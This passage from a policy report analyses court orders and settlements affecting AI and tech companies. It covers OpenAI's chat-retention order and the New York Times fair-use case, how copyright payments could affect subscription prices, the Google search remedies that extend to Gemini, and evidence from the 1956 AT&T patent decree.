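No judge ordered any of these changes. A court that ruled against Suno could have awarded damages or barred it from using the recordings, but would have been unlikely to set a limit of 20 downloads a month. In a settlement, the two sides can redesign a product in as much detail as they like, and users take no part in the negotiations.

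### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued the May 2025 order to keep deleted chats, telling OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data". OpenAI's formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), said that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and that no evidence justified such a broad demand.

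The order was meant to preserve evidence, so the *Times* could get it without meeting the test for a preliminary injunction, which includes showing that it was likely to win. Yet for more than four months, the order took away a privacy protection from people who had nothing to do with the case. It is unusually clear that the order caused this, because OpenAI fought it and returned to its normal deletion policy when the duty ended.

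The harm to users is harder to judge. OpenAI said it stored the chats separately and let only a small legal and security team see them. Someone who deleted a question about an illness could no longer count on it being erased, but probably nobody read it. The risk was that a hacker would steal the data or a court would later order OpenAI to hand it over.

The order did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their data. The software developer Simon Willison called it a "massive competitive disadvantage" for OpenAI, since other paying customers might move to a company that could still promise to delete their data.

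In October 2025, after the order had ended, OpenAI said it was still holding some user data from April to September because the *Times* continued to demand it.

In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted books and articles. The same order gave the newspapers and authors parts of OpenAI president Greg Brockman's journal, which was already known from Musk's case.

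### Waiting for a ruling on fair use

The *Times* case could settle a question *Bartz* left open, because it concerns a model's output as well as its training data. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of five news organizations each asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule in their favor without a trial.

OpenAI said it had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers said the companies had taken 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Both figures could be right, because the publishers were counting articles that went into ChatGPT rather than reproductions in its output.

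OpenAI's figure works out to one reproduction in about 830,000 logs. At that rate, a service with a billion monthly chats would produce about 1,200 reproductions a month. The rate may have been higher before OpenAI added its filter, which would explain why the plaintiffs wanted the earlier logs.

Stein sits in New York and does not have to follow Alsup, a California judge. If he did adopt Alsup's reasoning, the 10.8 million articles would matter less than how OpenAI obtained them.

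The US government supports OpenAI and Microsoft, and told Stein that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that several of the supporting briefs attacked the theory of market dilution. Under this theory, which Alsup rejected, AI-generated text can harm authors by flooding the market even if it copies none of their sentences.

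On October 23 the news organizations replied that the technology companies wanted to be free to copy entire articles, as Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reported. Stein had not ruled by November 2. The last briefs were due on November 6, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) said that a win for the *Times* could "wreak havoc" on AI companies' business models and that a loss could weaken publishers' control over their work. The losing side would probably appeal first.

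An appeals court's ruling would carry more weight because trial judges in its region have to follow it. At the start of 2026, Law360 was following two pending appeals on fair use, one involving Microsoft and the other ROSS Intelligence, a legal research startup.

In September the Ninth Circuit ruled for OpenAI and Microsoft in a suit by anonymous programmers who accused them of taking code from GitHub, a site for sharing software. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the programmers lost because they had not given the court proper notice of their theory about AI inputs. The decision ended one legal threat to the companies but set no precedent on fair use for other developers.

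A clear precedent would change what copyright owners can charge. In an invented example, a publisher's claim is worth $100 million if training is not fair use and nothing if it is. If both sides give the publisher a 40% chance of winning, they have reason to settle for about $40 million. An appeals ruling that cut the chance to 10% would reduce that amount to about $10 million, and one that raised the chance to 80% would increase it to about $80 million.

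Even if developers won on training, piracy claims might keep their value, as they did in *Bartz*. The authors suing OpenAI are pursuing such claims. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company's in-house lawyers to hand over their messages about deleting a set of pirated books, according to Law360.

### A $1.5 billion payment and a 2% royalty

Would subscribers end up paying for any of this? One-off payments usually leave prices alone, while charges that grow with sales tend to raise them, and copyright costs can take either form. An example shows how large the difference might be. It assumes that:

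- one company sells the subscription and has no close rivals;
- at a monthly price of *p* dollars, it has 36 − *p* million subscribers;
- each subscriber costs $4 a month to serve;
- the company already charges its most profitable price and can afford the payment.

Its monthly profit in millions of dollars is

(*p* − 4) × (36 − *p*).

The best price is $20, which brings in 16 million subscribers and a profit of $256 million a month.

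Now the company pays $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit. It still earns more by keeping its price at $20 than by raising it to $24 to cover the settlement, which comes to about $94 per subscriber, or nearly $4 a month over two years. At $24 the company would have only 12 million subscribers and a monthly profit of $240 million, and it would owe the $1.5 billion at either price.

Suppose it agrees instead to pay copyright owners 2% of its subscription revenue, which is 40 cents on a $20 plan. Its profit becomes

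(0.98*p* − 4) × (36 − *p*),

and the best price is about $20.04. The increase is so small because the royalty takes a share of the company's large profit margin and adds little to the cost of serving each customer.

If the license set a flat fee of 40 cents per subscriber, the best price would be $20.20. The price would rise more if competition had already pushed it down to cost. If serving a subscriber cost $20 and every company owed the 2%, each would have to charge about $20.41 to break even.

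| Copyright cost | Monthly price |
|---|---|
| One-off payment of $1.5 billion | $20.00 |
| 2% of revenue, one seller | $20.04 |
| 40 cents per subscriber, one seller | $20.20 |
| 2% of revenue, all rivals pay and none makes a profit | $20.41 |

The royalty is therefore more likely to raise the price, even though it costs the company much less. At 2%, the single seller would pay about $77 million a year and take almost 20 years to pay $1.5 billion.

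The result could change if the company were short of cash. Anthropic's settlement allowed for that possibility by splitting the $1.5 billion into four payments over two years. The last two are due early if Anthropic raises at least $5 billion from investors or sells shares in a large public offering. The two sides seem to have expected money from investors to cover much of the settlement.

Copyright payments can also recur. If a developer had to pay a large sum for every new model, it would treat the payment as a training cost and might release models less often.

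### Signs of a price effect

Suno is the closest evidence that copyright costs can reach customers. A Pro subscriber who downloads 50 songs a month now has to buy 30 of them separately or move to a more expensive plan. This raises the price for people who download many songs, even if the monthly fee stays the same, but not for those who only listen on Suno.

Suno has said artists should share in the value of the music people make, but it doesn't explain in its notice who gets the money from extra downloads. Some of it may be new profit for Suno.

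A similar effect would be hard to detect at Anthropic or OpenAI, because their prices also depend on computing costs, new models and competition. An increase of 4 or 20 cents would be too small to distinguish from changes with those causes. A developer's statement that it raised a price because of a licence would be better evidence than the timing of the increase.

### Can only rich developers afford licenses?

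Many people who want AI training to be fair use argue that licensing would protect the biggest companies. If a publishers' group charged every developer $300 million a year, a company with 16 million subscribers would pay about $19 per subscriber. A startup with 1 million would pay $300, more than the $240 a year that a $20 monthly plan brings in. If startups gave up, the remaining companies would face less pressure to keep prices down.

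Finding the owners of millions of books is also expensive. Anthropic argued in *Bartz* that making deals would cost more than it was worth, and that it would have to stop dealing with copyright owners or stop developing the technology. A startup would find these deals even harder to make.

The settlements are consistent with the argument. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion without changing Claude, while Udio, which described itself as "a small company", gave up a feature its customers loved. But the record companies wanted to keep generated songs off other platforms, so they might have demanded the same from a richer company.

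The authors in *Bartz* replied that a market for training licenses was already emerging, and another large technology company had made a deal with a major publisher. Alsup thought the evidence could support either side. He assumed the authors were right about the market but held that copyright law did not entitle them to it.

Copyright owners can also argue that startups should pay for works just as they pay for chips and engineers. An organization that sold licences for many works at once would cut the cost of finding each owner, as such organizations already do for music on the radio. Developers can also avoid negotiations by buying used books, if courts accept Alsup's view of training.

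The objection is strongest against large flat fees and exclusive deals. It is much weaker against a percentage royalty open to everyone, because at 2% the startup with 1 million subscribers would owe only $4.8 million a year. A royalty is easier on small developers but adds a little to prices right away, whereas a large flat fee may not affect prices at first but may raise them later by driving out competitors.

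## United States v. Google: search remedies that reach AI assistants

In *United States v. Google*, a judge wrote the terms, whereas most of the product changes in the copyright cases came from private settlements. The case began in 2020 as a dispute about web search, but the final judgment of December 2025 also limits how Google can get its AI assistant, Gemini, onto other companies' phones and browsers. It also requires Google to share search data with rivals, which may include OpenAI. The limits on Gemini took effect in February 2026, but the data sharing has been much slower to start. Both sides have appealed.

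### The default deals

For years, Google paid other companies to make its search engine the default on their products. The California Lawyers Association lists Apple, Mozilla, Verizon, AT&T, Samsung and Motorola among its partners, and PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* puts the cost at more than $26 billion in 2021. On August 5, 2024, after a nine-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that Google had illegally used these deals to maintain monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. Many people never switch from the default search engine, so rivals such as Bing and DuckDuckGo had fewer users and less data to learn from. Search is free, so advertisers bore the direct cost. MediaPost's *DOJ Fights Google's 'Premature' Request To Stay Antitrust Order* reports that Mehta found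 Google had charged them "supracompetitive prices", meaning more than it could have charged in a competitive market.

### How Gemini came into the case

People now ask chatbots many of the questions they used to type into a search engine, so Google could have protected its search business by buying exclusive placement for Gemini. Mehta did not find that Google had a monopoly in AI, and ChatGPT did not exist when the government sued.

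The US Department of Justice argued in its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* (2024) that an antitrust remedy can reach related markets. The government warned in its revised proposal of March 2025, which the State of Tennessee (2025) published, that Google could use AI to entrench its search monopoly.

Mehta accepted that the remedy should cover AI. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) applies to any generative AI product whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics from publicly available information. That covers Gemini and ChatGPT, but probably not a tool that only makes images or writes code.

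### What Google can still buy

Google may still pay a phone maker to install Gemini or make it the default. What it can't do is attach certain conditions to the money or to its other software. On devices sold in the United States, Google may not:

- require a phone maker to install Gemini in order to get the Play Store or another Google app;
- pay a phone maker or wireless carrier to keep a rival's AI assistant off its devices;
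- make payment for placing Search depend on placing Gemini too, or the reverse;
- sign a placement deal for Search, Chrome, Assistant or Gemini that lasts more than a year.

Apple and other browser developers get some extra freedom in their default deals with Google. Google can't require Apple to make it the default on Macs as a condition of paying for the default on iPhones, and a default deal must expressly let Apple promote rival search engines and assistants.

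The time limit could matter a lot for a product that improves as quickly as AI. In an invented example, a phone maker sells the default assistant spot to the highest bidder. The spot is worth $10 per phone each year to Google. It is worth $6 to a rival in the first year, $9 in the second and $12 in the third, because the rival's assistant is getting better. In an auction for a three-year contract, Google can bid up to $30 and the rival only $27, so Google keeps the spot for all three years. If the phone maker holds an auction every year, the rival wins in the third.

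But annual auctions don't help a rival that can never outbid Google. If Google's advertising business makes the spot worth $20 a year to it, Google wins every auction, even if users would prefer the other assistant. The rival won't be the default, but it may still get onto the phone because Google can no longer pay the manufacturer to leave it off.

### Data, search results and their price

Mehta also ordered a form of compulsory licensing, which means making a company let others use its patents, data or technical information, free or at a set price. Google has to offer "qualified competitors" four things:

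| What Google must provide | What it contains | Price | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search index data | Web addresses, duplicates, dates when Google first saw and last visited each page, spam scores | Marginal cost | No ranking signals |
| User data | Records of how people search, which Google uses to build two of its ranking systems | Marginal cost | At least two releases; the court sets the number |
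| Search results | Google's answers to a rival's queries, in real time | No worse than other customers' terms | 40% of the rival's US queries in the first year, then less |
| Search text ads | Ads to show beside the rival's results | No worse than other customers' terms | US queries from human users |

A rival would learn from the index data which pages exist and which ones Google considers spam, but would still have to collect the pages and decide how to rank them. The user data could help with ranking, because it shows what people did after they saw Google's results.

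Marginal cost here means the extra cost to Google of supplying one more rival. If Google had spent $5 billion on its index and preparing and sending the data cost $200,000 (again, invented figures), the rival would pay $200,000. These terms are much better for the rival than those for search results, for which it may have to pay as much as Google's existing customers do.

The licenses for search results last five years, and the allowance shrinks over that time to encourage rivals to invest in their own search engines. A company that handled a billion US queries a year could send Google 400 million of them in the first year.

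Another restriction that may affect AI companies is that Google doesn't have to answer "synthetic" queries, only those from human users. The judgment doesn't define "synthetic." A chatbot often turns one question into several searches of its own, and OpenAI and Google could easily disagree about whether those searches are synthetic.

### Who qualifies, and what happens to users' data

A company that offers an AI assistant can apply even if it has no search engine. To qualify, it must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show a plan to invest and compete in or with the search or search-ad markets. It has to renew its certification every year. The government decides who qualifies, with advice from a technical committee.

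Google (2025) had objected to the government's definitions of AI products and eligible competitors, and was also worried that the data would be resold. The judgment lets recipients use the data only to serve people through a search engine, search text ads or an AI product, and they can't share or sell it without permission from the committee or the court.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a search for a rare illness in a small town can identify someone even if Google removes the name and account number. Unusual searches are also the ones a small rival most needs help with, because it sees so few of them. AEI's *Google avoids breakup but faces new data sharing requirements* asked how anyone could anonymize such data and keep it useful. Google's witnesses made a similar point at the trial, according to Michigan Public (2025).

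Mehta left the details to the government and the committee. Google doesn't have to share user data until they have chosen the privacy safeguards. It then has up to six months to build those safeguards. People outside the lawsuit have to rely on others to protect their data, as with the order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations.

The committee has five experts. The federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each chose one, and those three chose the other two. Google pays for the committee, which can inspect the company's source code, interview its employees and investigate complaints from rivals. The committee advises and monitors, while the court still settles serious disputes. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites the committee in the earlier Microsoft case as a precedent.

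### Why Google kept Chrome

The government wanted Google to sell Chrome, its web browser, and perhaps later the Android operating system. Mehta refused both requests in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). He wrote that the plaintiffs had "overreached" because Google had not used these assets "to effect any illegal restraints". The illegal restraints were in Google's contracts with other companies, so he changed those contracts instead.

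AI also counted against a breakup. Mehta wrote that established companies and startups were putting "hundreds of billions of dollars" into AI products that threatened traditional search, as quoted in Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*. In *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case*, the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed takes this to mean that a breakup was hard to justify in such a fast-changing market.

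AI led Mehta to extend the contract rules to a new product, but also made him less willing to restructure Google. These conclusions are compatible, because if AI assistants could weaken Google's dominance in search, a judge can reasonably concentrate on stopping Google from blocking them. But he may have overestimated the threat. Heavy investment shows that investors expect AI to change how people search, but it doesn't show that Google will lose its position. Google might even strengthen that position, since it owns a leading assistant as well as the dominant search engine.

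Chrome matters more if that happens, because the judgment restricts Google's deals with other browser developers and device makers but doesn't stop Google from building Gemini into its own browser. The developer of a rival assistant can bid for a place in Safari but has no similar right to one in Chrome.

### Too weak or too strong?

The government's main complaint is that Google can still pay to be the default. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government has asked the appeals court to reverse Mehta's decision to let Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' warning that Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

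This argument is strong because, as the auction example shows, a company that became rich through an illegal monopoly can outbid its rivals even in an open contest. Mehta answered that a ban on payments would also hurt Google's partners and their customers. Browser developers such as Mozilla depend on the money, and Apple might keep Google as the default without being paid, which would leave Google with the same users and lower costs. The government has to show that rivals would gain enough to outweigh these effects.

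Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose more than 6% after the September ruling, PPC Land reported. Investors had evidently feared harsher remedies, but the rise doesn't show that the remedies are too weak to restore competition.

Google objects that the data sharing goes too far. It argued that if it hands over its data and then wins the appeal, it can't get its trade secrets back, according to The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). Critics also worry that rivals will copy Google instead of building something better. Mehta thought it unlikely that a qualified competitor would want to become "a Google clone", because it has to show a plan to compete before it gets anything, Courthouse News reported.

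The judgment also lets Google keep its algorithms and ranking signals secret. That partly answers the objection about trade secrets, although a rival might be able to infer something about Google's methods from the user data. The concern that shared data can't be taken back is more convincing, and it is a good reason to decide the appeal before Google has to share very much.

### The appeal and the request for a stay

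Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the requirements to share data and supply results, but not the one-year limit on contracts. On May 7 he refused a stay, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). He reasoned that Google couldn't yet show irreparable harm because nobody knew who would get the data or under what safeguards. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* notes that Google may ask again later.

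The government filed its own appeal in February. Google argued in an October brief that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If the D.C. Circuit agrees that the default deals were ordinary competition, it could overturn the whole judgment, including the rules on Gemini. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

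Mehta can also change his own order. At a hearing in April, he wondered aloud whether new technology would require further changes, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. Google LLC*.

### The first year

The contract rules have been in force since February 3, 2026, and Google said later that month that it had done everything necessary to comply. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) says the government obtained a recent agreement between Google and an unnamed company and was checking whether the agreement followed the rules.

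The rules may not cover one large AI deal. In January, Apple and Google announced a multiyear agreement to base Apple's own AI models on Gemini. The one-year limit applies to deals for distributing Google's products. If Apple uses Google's technology inside Siri and offers the result as an Apple product, Google could argue that the limit doesn't apply. Users would then get an assistant built partly by Google, even though the Gemini app isn't the default.

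Work on data sharing has barely begun. The first three members of the committee couldn't start until March 30, after two months of contract negotiations. In early April they asked Google for advice on security standards and for an interview with an employee who knew the subject. A month later, according to the government, Google still hadn't named the employee. The government expected rivals to get access in "late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest".

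Even that estimate looks optimistic for user data. The committee still had only three members when the government gave it in early May. Mehta later appointed the other two, a Yale professor and a technology executive, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*. If the government had approved the privacy safeguards on September 1, Google could have taken until March 2027 to build them. Index data could arrive sooner, because Google has to provide it within 30 days of certifying a rival's eligibility, unless it gets an extension.

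Google had nearly 90% of the US search market when Mehta chose the remedies, according to California Insider's *Federal Judge Orders Google to Share Data With Search Competitors*. Rivals did not yet have Google's data in the months that followed, so data sharing could not have caused any decline in that share. The new contract rules might have contributed, but so might chatbots, which were already growing in popularity before the judgment. Better evidence of the rules' effect would be a phone maker adding a rival assistant after its old contract with Google ended and saying that the new rules had made this possible.

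Rivals may get useful data in Europe first. In July 2026 the European Union ordered Google to share anonymized search data with other search engines and with AI chatbots that search the web (Southern, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*, 2026). The terms include daily records, five years of access and prices based on cost, and Google's attempt to have more than 90% of unique queries removed from the data failed (Rijo, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, 2026). On September 29 Google asked an EU court to suspend the order, as The News International (2026) reported.

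## The 1956 AT&T decree: opening a company's patents to others

Google's rivals are still waiting for its search data, so nobody can measure what that order achieves, but there are decades of evidence from an older case. In January 1956 AT&T, which dominated the US telephone business, settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to let almost anyone use its existing patents for free. It kept its factories and its network but had to stay out of most other businesses. Inventors outside the telephone industry then built more on its patents, but the free patents made little difference within the industry, where the government had wanted more competition.

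### A suit to break up the Bell System

AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, controlled 98% of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. The local operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, an AT&T subsidiary that made over 90% of the country's telephone equipment. Another subsidiary, Bell Labs, did the research and invented the transistor, the small electronic switch and amplifier on which modern computers depend.

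The US government sued AT&T in January 1949, according to the working paper *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). The government accused AT&T of shutting out other equipment makers through exclusive contracts and by refusing to license patents. It wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted competitive bidding for equipment and patent licenses at reasonable royalties.

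The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, opposed a breakup. It helped AT&T get the case frozen in 1952, during the Korean War. After President Eisenhower took office, his attorney general asked AT&T to suggest concessions "with no real injury". In June 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents at reasonable royalties. In the final deal, AT&T agreed to license its existing patents for free and accept limits on its business, but it kept Western Electric.

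Judge Thomas Meaney signed the consent decree on January 24, 1956. Biunno, a later judge in the case, noted in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981) that the court had heard no testimony and decided no issue of fact or law. The decree therefore shows the terms AT&T would accept, which may differ from what a court would have ordered after a trial.

### What AT&T gave up

The main terms were:

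- AT&T had to license its existing patents royalty-free to any applicant except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had patent-sharing agreements with it.
- It had to license later patents to any applicant at reasonable royalties. Gilbert (2019) adds that licensees had to offer their own relevant patents on reasonable terms in return.
- It could operate only in regulated telecommunications. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported that it had to sell Westrex, which made sound equipment for films.

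The free licenses covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents in force. About 42% of the 7,820 mainly concerned telephone and telegraph equipment. The rest were spread over many other fields, because Bell Labs did basic science and had worked on military projects during the Second World War.

AT&T had previously charged royalties of 1% to 6% of a product's net sales price, with lower rates for companies that offered patents of their own. On a $20 product, the royalty would have been 20 cents to $1.20.

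### Too lenient?

Antitrust officials called the decree a "major victory". A subcommittee of the House of Representatives investigated it and concluded in 1959 that it was "devoid of merit", because Western Electric was still the Bell System's exclusive supplier.

In May 1954 Stanley Barnes, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that licensing at reasonable royalties was "only good window dressing", since Western Electric's competitors could no longer catch up. He later defended the decree, arguing that confining AT&T to a regulated business was enough to prevent excessive prices and stop it from excluding other suppliers.

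Investors seem to have liked the direction of the talks. AT&T's shares gained about 11% relative to other companies in the Dow Jones index in early 1954, with a jump in the month its managers discussed a settlement with the attorney general. Signing the decree had little further effect on the price. Shareholders were probably relieved to avoid a breakup, but that doesn't prove the terms were bad for the public.

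### Counting the inventions that followed

A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, even if they are free to use. Watzinger and colleagues therefore used citations to measure how much other companies built on Bell's inventions.

The study focused on patents published before 1949, because AT&T might have changed what it patented once the government sued. It compared 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other owners. It matched each Bell patent with patents that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations in the five years before 1949. From 1949 to 1954, the two groups received citations at about the same rate.

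The working paper's estimates imply these averages for citations per patent per year, leaving out companies' citations of their own patents:

| | 1949–1954 | 1955–1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Comparison patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |

Citations fell in both groups because inventors cite old patents less often. If the Bell patents had followed the comparison group, they would have received 0.179 − 0.064 = 0.115 citations a year. They received 0.020 more than that, or about 17%.

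The second period starts in 1955 because companies could already have expected the licenses by then. The journal version, published under the same title by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), also found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Its main chart, described in the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), shows the two groups separating in 1956 and coming back together around 1960, roughly when the Bell patents expired.

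If all 7,820 patents benefited equally, the decree produced about 940 extra citations in six years, or one for every eight patents. The additional inventions were worth up to $5.7 billion, according to the working paper. This is an upper limit because it assumes none of them would have existed without the decree.

To check whether something else had made Bell's technology more popular at the same time, the researchers looked at General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, none of which gained new rights from the decree. These four had supplied 12% of the citations to Bell patents, and their citations did not rise, which is good evidence that the licenses mattered.

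### Small companies gained most

Citations to Bell patents rose by 32% among young and small patent owners, meaning inventors or companies that had filed their first patent less than 10 years earlier and had fewer than 10 patents before 1949. Citations by everyone else rose by about 6%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Young and small owners made only a third of all citations to Bell patents but accounted for about 70% of the overall increase.

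The old licensing system helps explain the difference. AT&T preferred to trade patents, and start-ups had few to offer. Under the decree, start-ups no longer had to bargain for a license.

The increase in citations came from inventors with no connection to Bell. Citations by former Bell employees and their co-inventors fell, even though some important researchers left around this time, including William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, who started his own company.

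### Free patents but no customers

Nearly all the extra citations came from fields unrelated to telephone equipment, such as measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and motor vehicles.

Suppose a small company used a free Bell patent to make a better telephone. It would have had almost nobody to sell to, because the Bell operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A witness told Congress that it was "rather a useless thing" to have the right to make a product without a market for it. If the company had put the same technology into a measuring instrument, AT&T could not have kept the company from its customers.

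AT&T's later breakup supports this explanation. The government sued again in 1974, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984. Those companies could then buy equipment from anyone, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimates that telecommunications patenting rose by 19% relative to similar technologies, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 31%. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, but it produced no fewer top inventions.

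The two studies cover different decades and use different comparisons, so their percentages don't show which remedy was stronger. The studies do suggest that telephone equipment makers needed customers as well as patents. Similarly, an order to share data, like the one against Google, may achieve little if rivals can't reach users.

### The transistor licenses of 1952

AT&T began licensing its transistor patents on standard terms in 1952, four years before the decree, while it faced the antitrust suit. Licensees paid $25,000 in advance, which counted toward later royalties. More than 100 people from about 40 companies attended a nine-day course on how to make transistors, and over 30 companies bought licenses. Sony bought one in 1953, when it was a struggling young company, and by 1957 it had launched a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units.

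*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) found that other companies' citations to the transistor patents rose by about 130% relative to similar patents. The increase did not grow when royalties dropped to zero in 1956, so access and training seem to have mattered more than the price, at least for this invention. However, the estimate rests on only 72 transistor patents, and the transistor was so unusual that a fair comparison is hard to find.

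Many commentators thought AT&T was trying to appease the government, which would make the program an example of the anticipation channel. Bell's engineers also hoped to learn from other companies' improvements, so AT&T might have licensed the transistor even without a lawsuit. Either way, the 1956 decree wasn't the only cause of the semiconductor industry's growth.

### How far the evidence goes

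Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation. Patent examiners add some of them, a minor improvement counts as much as a major one, and unpatented inventions don't appear. The studies also don't measure what customers paid or whether products improved.

A bigger problem is that the decree both required free licenses and barred AT&T from entering other industries. A start-up that used a Bell patent in electronics knew that AT&T would not become its competitor. The ban gave no such protection in telecommunications, where the extra citations did not appear. This difference could explain part of the pattern that the researchers attribute to AT&T's control of the telephone market.

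The four companies that gained no new patent rights provide some evidence against this. The ban protected them from AT&T too, but they did not cite Bell's patents more. But large companies may have feared AT&T less than start-ups did, so the two effects remain hard to separate.

AT&T kept investing in research after the decree. Bell Labs grew from 6,000 employees in 1950 to 12,000 in 1960, although it focused more on telecommunications. But AT&T was unusual because regulators set its prices to allow a certain return on its investment. A company that depended on profits from its inventions might have cut back on research.

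Langlois (2024) argues that antitrust scrutiny has often slowed innovation or pushed it in unintended directions. The decree's ban on other businesses could be an example, since it gave one of the world's best laboratories less reason to work on anything but telephones. The ban also caused problems later. By 1981 telecommunications regulators wanted AT&T to sell terminals and advanced data services through a separate subsidiary, but the Justice Department said the decree prohibited this, and AT&T had to ask the court to decide.

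### Patents and model weights

Patents must publicly describe the inventions they cover, so other companies could already read about Bell's inventions, and the decree gave them permission to use them. Frontier AI developers usually keep their best models' weights and training methods secret. Free licenses to an AI company's patents would therefore probably help its rivals much less than Bell's did, and a court that wanted a similar effect might have to order the company to share those secrets.

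| | Bell's patents | Model weights | Training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals already had | A published description | Usually only paid access to the model | Research papers and guesses |
| What an order would add | Legal permission | A working copy | The knowledge to build similar models |
| Could a court reverse it? | Yes, by ending the license | Not reliably, once others have copies | No, once people have learned them |
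| Added risk of misuse | Small | Users could remove the safeguards | More groups could build dangerous models |

Courts have approved transfers of secret knowledge before. Judge Frankel described a decree involving the Swiss chemical company CIBA that gave a new dye company technical information and manufacturing know-how as well as patent licenses. That decree helped one chosen company, while Bell's patents were open to almost any applicant. Applying Bell's rule to a powerful model's weights would give access to people who wanted to use the model for cyberattacks.

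A judge could limit the weights to vetted companies with good security, but a theft from any one of them could still put the model beyond anyone's control. The judge could instead make the developer sell access to the model on its own servers at a set price. The developer could then keep its safeguards and block abusers, but its rivals would depend on it for service. It might use safety as an excuse to refuse them, so someone would have to decide which refusals were justified.

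(Musk's request to place GPT-4 outside Microsoft's license was a different idea, because it would have taken one company's rights away without giving them to others.)

Start-ups might also gain less than they did in 1956. A company could use a free Bell patent in a small workshop, but running a large AI model takes expensive chips. Cloud companies that already own the chips would be best placed to use the weights, although competition among them could lower prices for everyone else.

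Slow litigation is a further obstacle. The AT&T suit took seven years, and the patents it freed had an average of 7.5 years of protection left. AI models become outdated much faster. If an order covered only the models that existed when a seven-year case began, rivals would get almost nothing of value. An order covering future models would be worth far more to them, but it would give the developer less reason to invest in training new ones. No regulator guarantees AI companies a return on that investment.

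## United States v. Microsoft: access to technical information, and its price

Microsoft's rivals wanted technical information that was secret and in some cases unwritten, unlike the patents AT&T had to license in 1956, which anyone could already read. A US court order to document and license this information occupied hundreds of Microsoft employees and kept the company under supervision until 2011. In Europe, Microsoft paid more than €1 billion in penalties for incomplete documents and unreasonable prices. It also cut its main license fee from 5.95% of a rival's product revenue to 0.4%.

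### From a break-up order to a settlement

The US government sued Microsoft on May 18, 1998 (Mackie, 2011, *Decade of Antitrust Scrutiny Ends for Microsoft*). The case concerned middleware, software that runs on an operating system and can itself run other programs. The main examples were Netscape's web browser and Sun Microsystems' Java. If enough programs ran on a browser, people could use them on any computer with that browser, and fewer people would need Windows.

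In 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for applications such as Office. The government reasoned that an independent applications company would want its programs to work with every operating system to bring in more customers.

Microsoft was never broken up. In June 2001 an appeals court agreed that the company had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly through contracts that stopped computer makers from supporting rival middleware. But it reversed the break-up order because Jackson had neither held a hearing on the remedy nor explained how it would restore competition. Page and Childers (2007), in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy*, add that the court doubted whether a break-up suited a company that had always been a single business.

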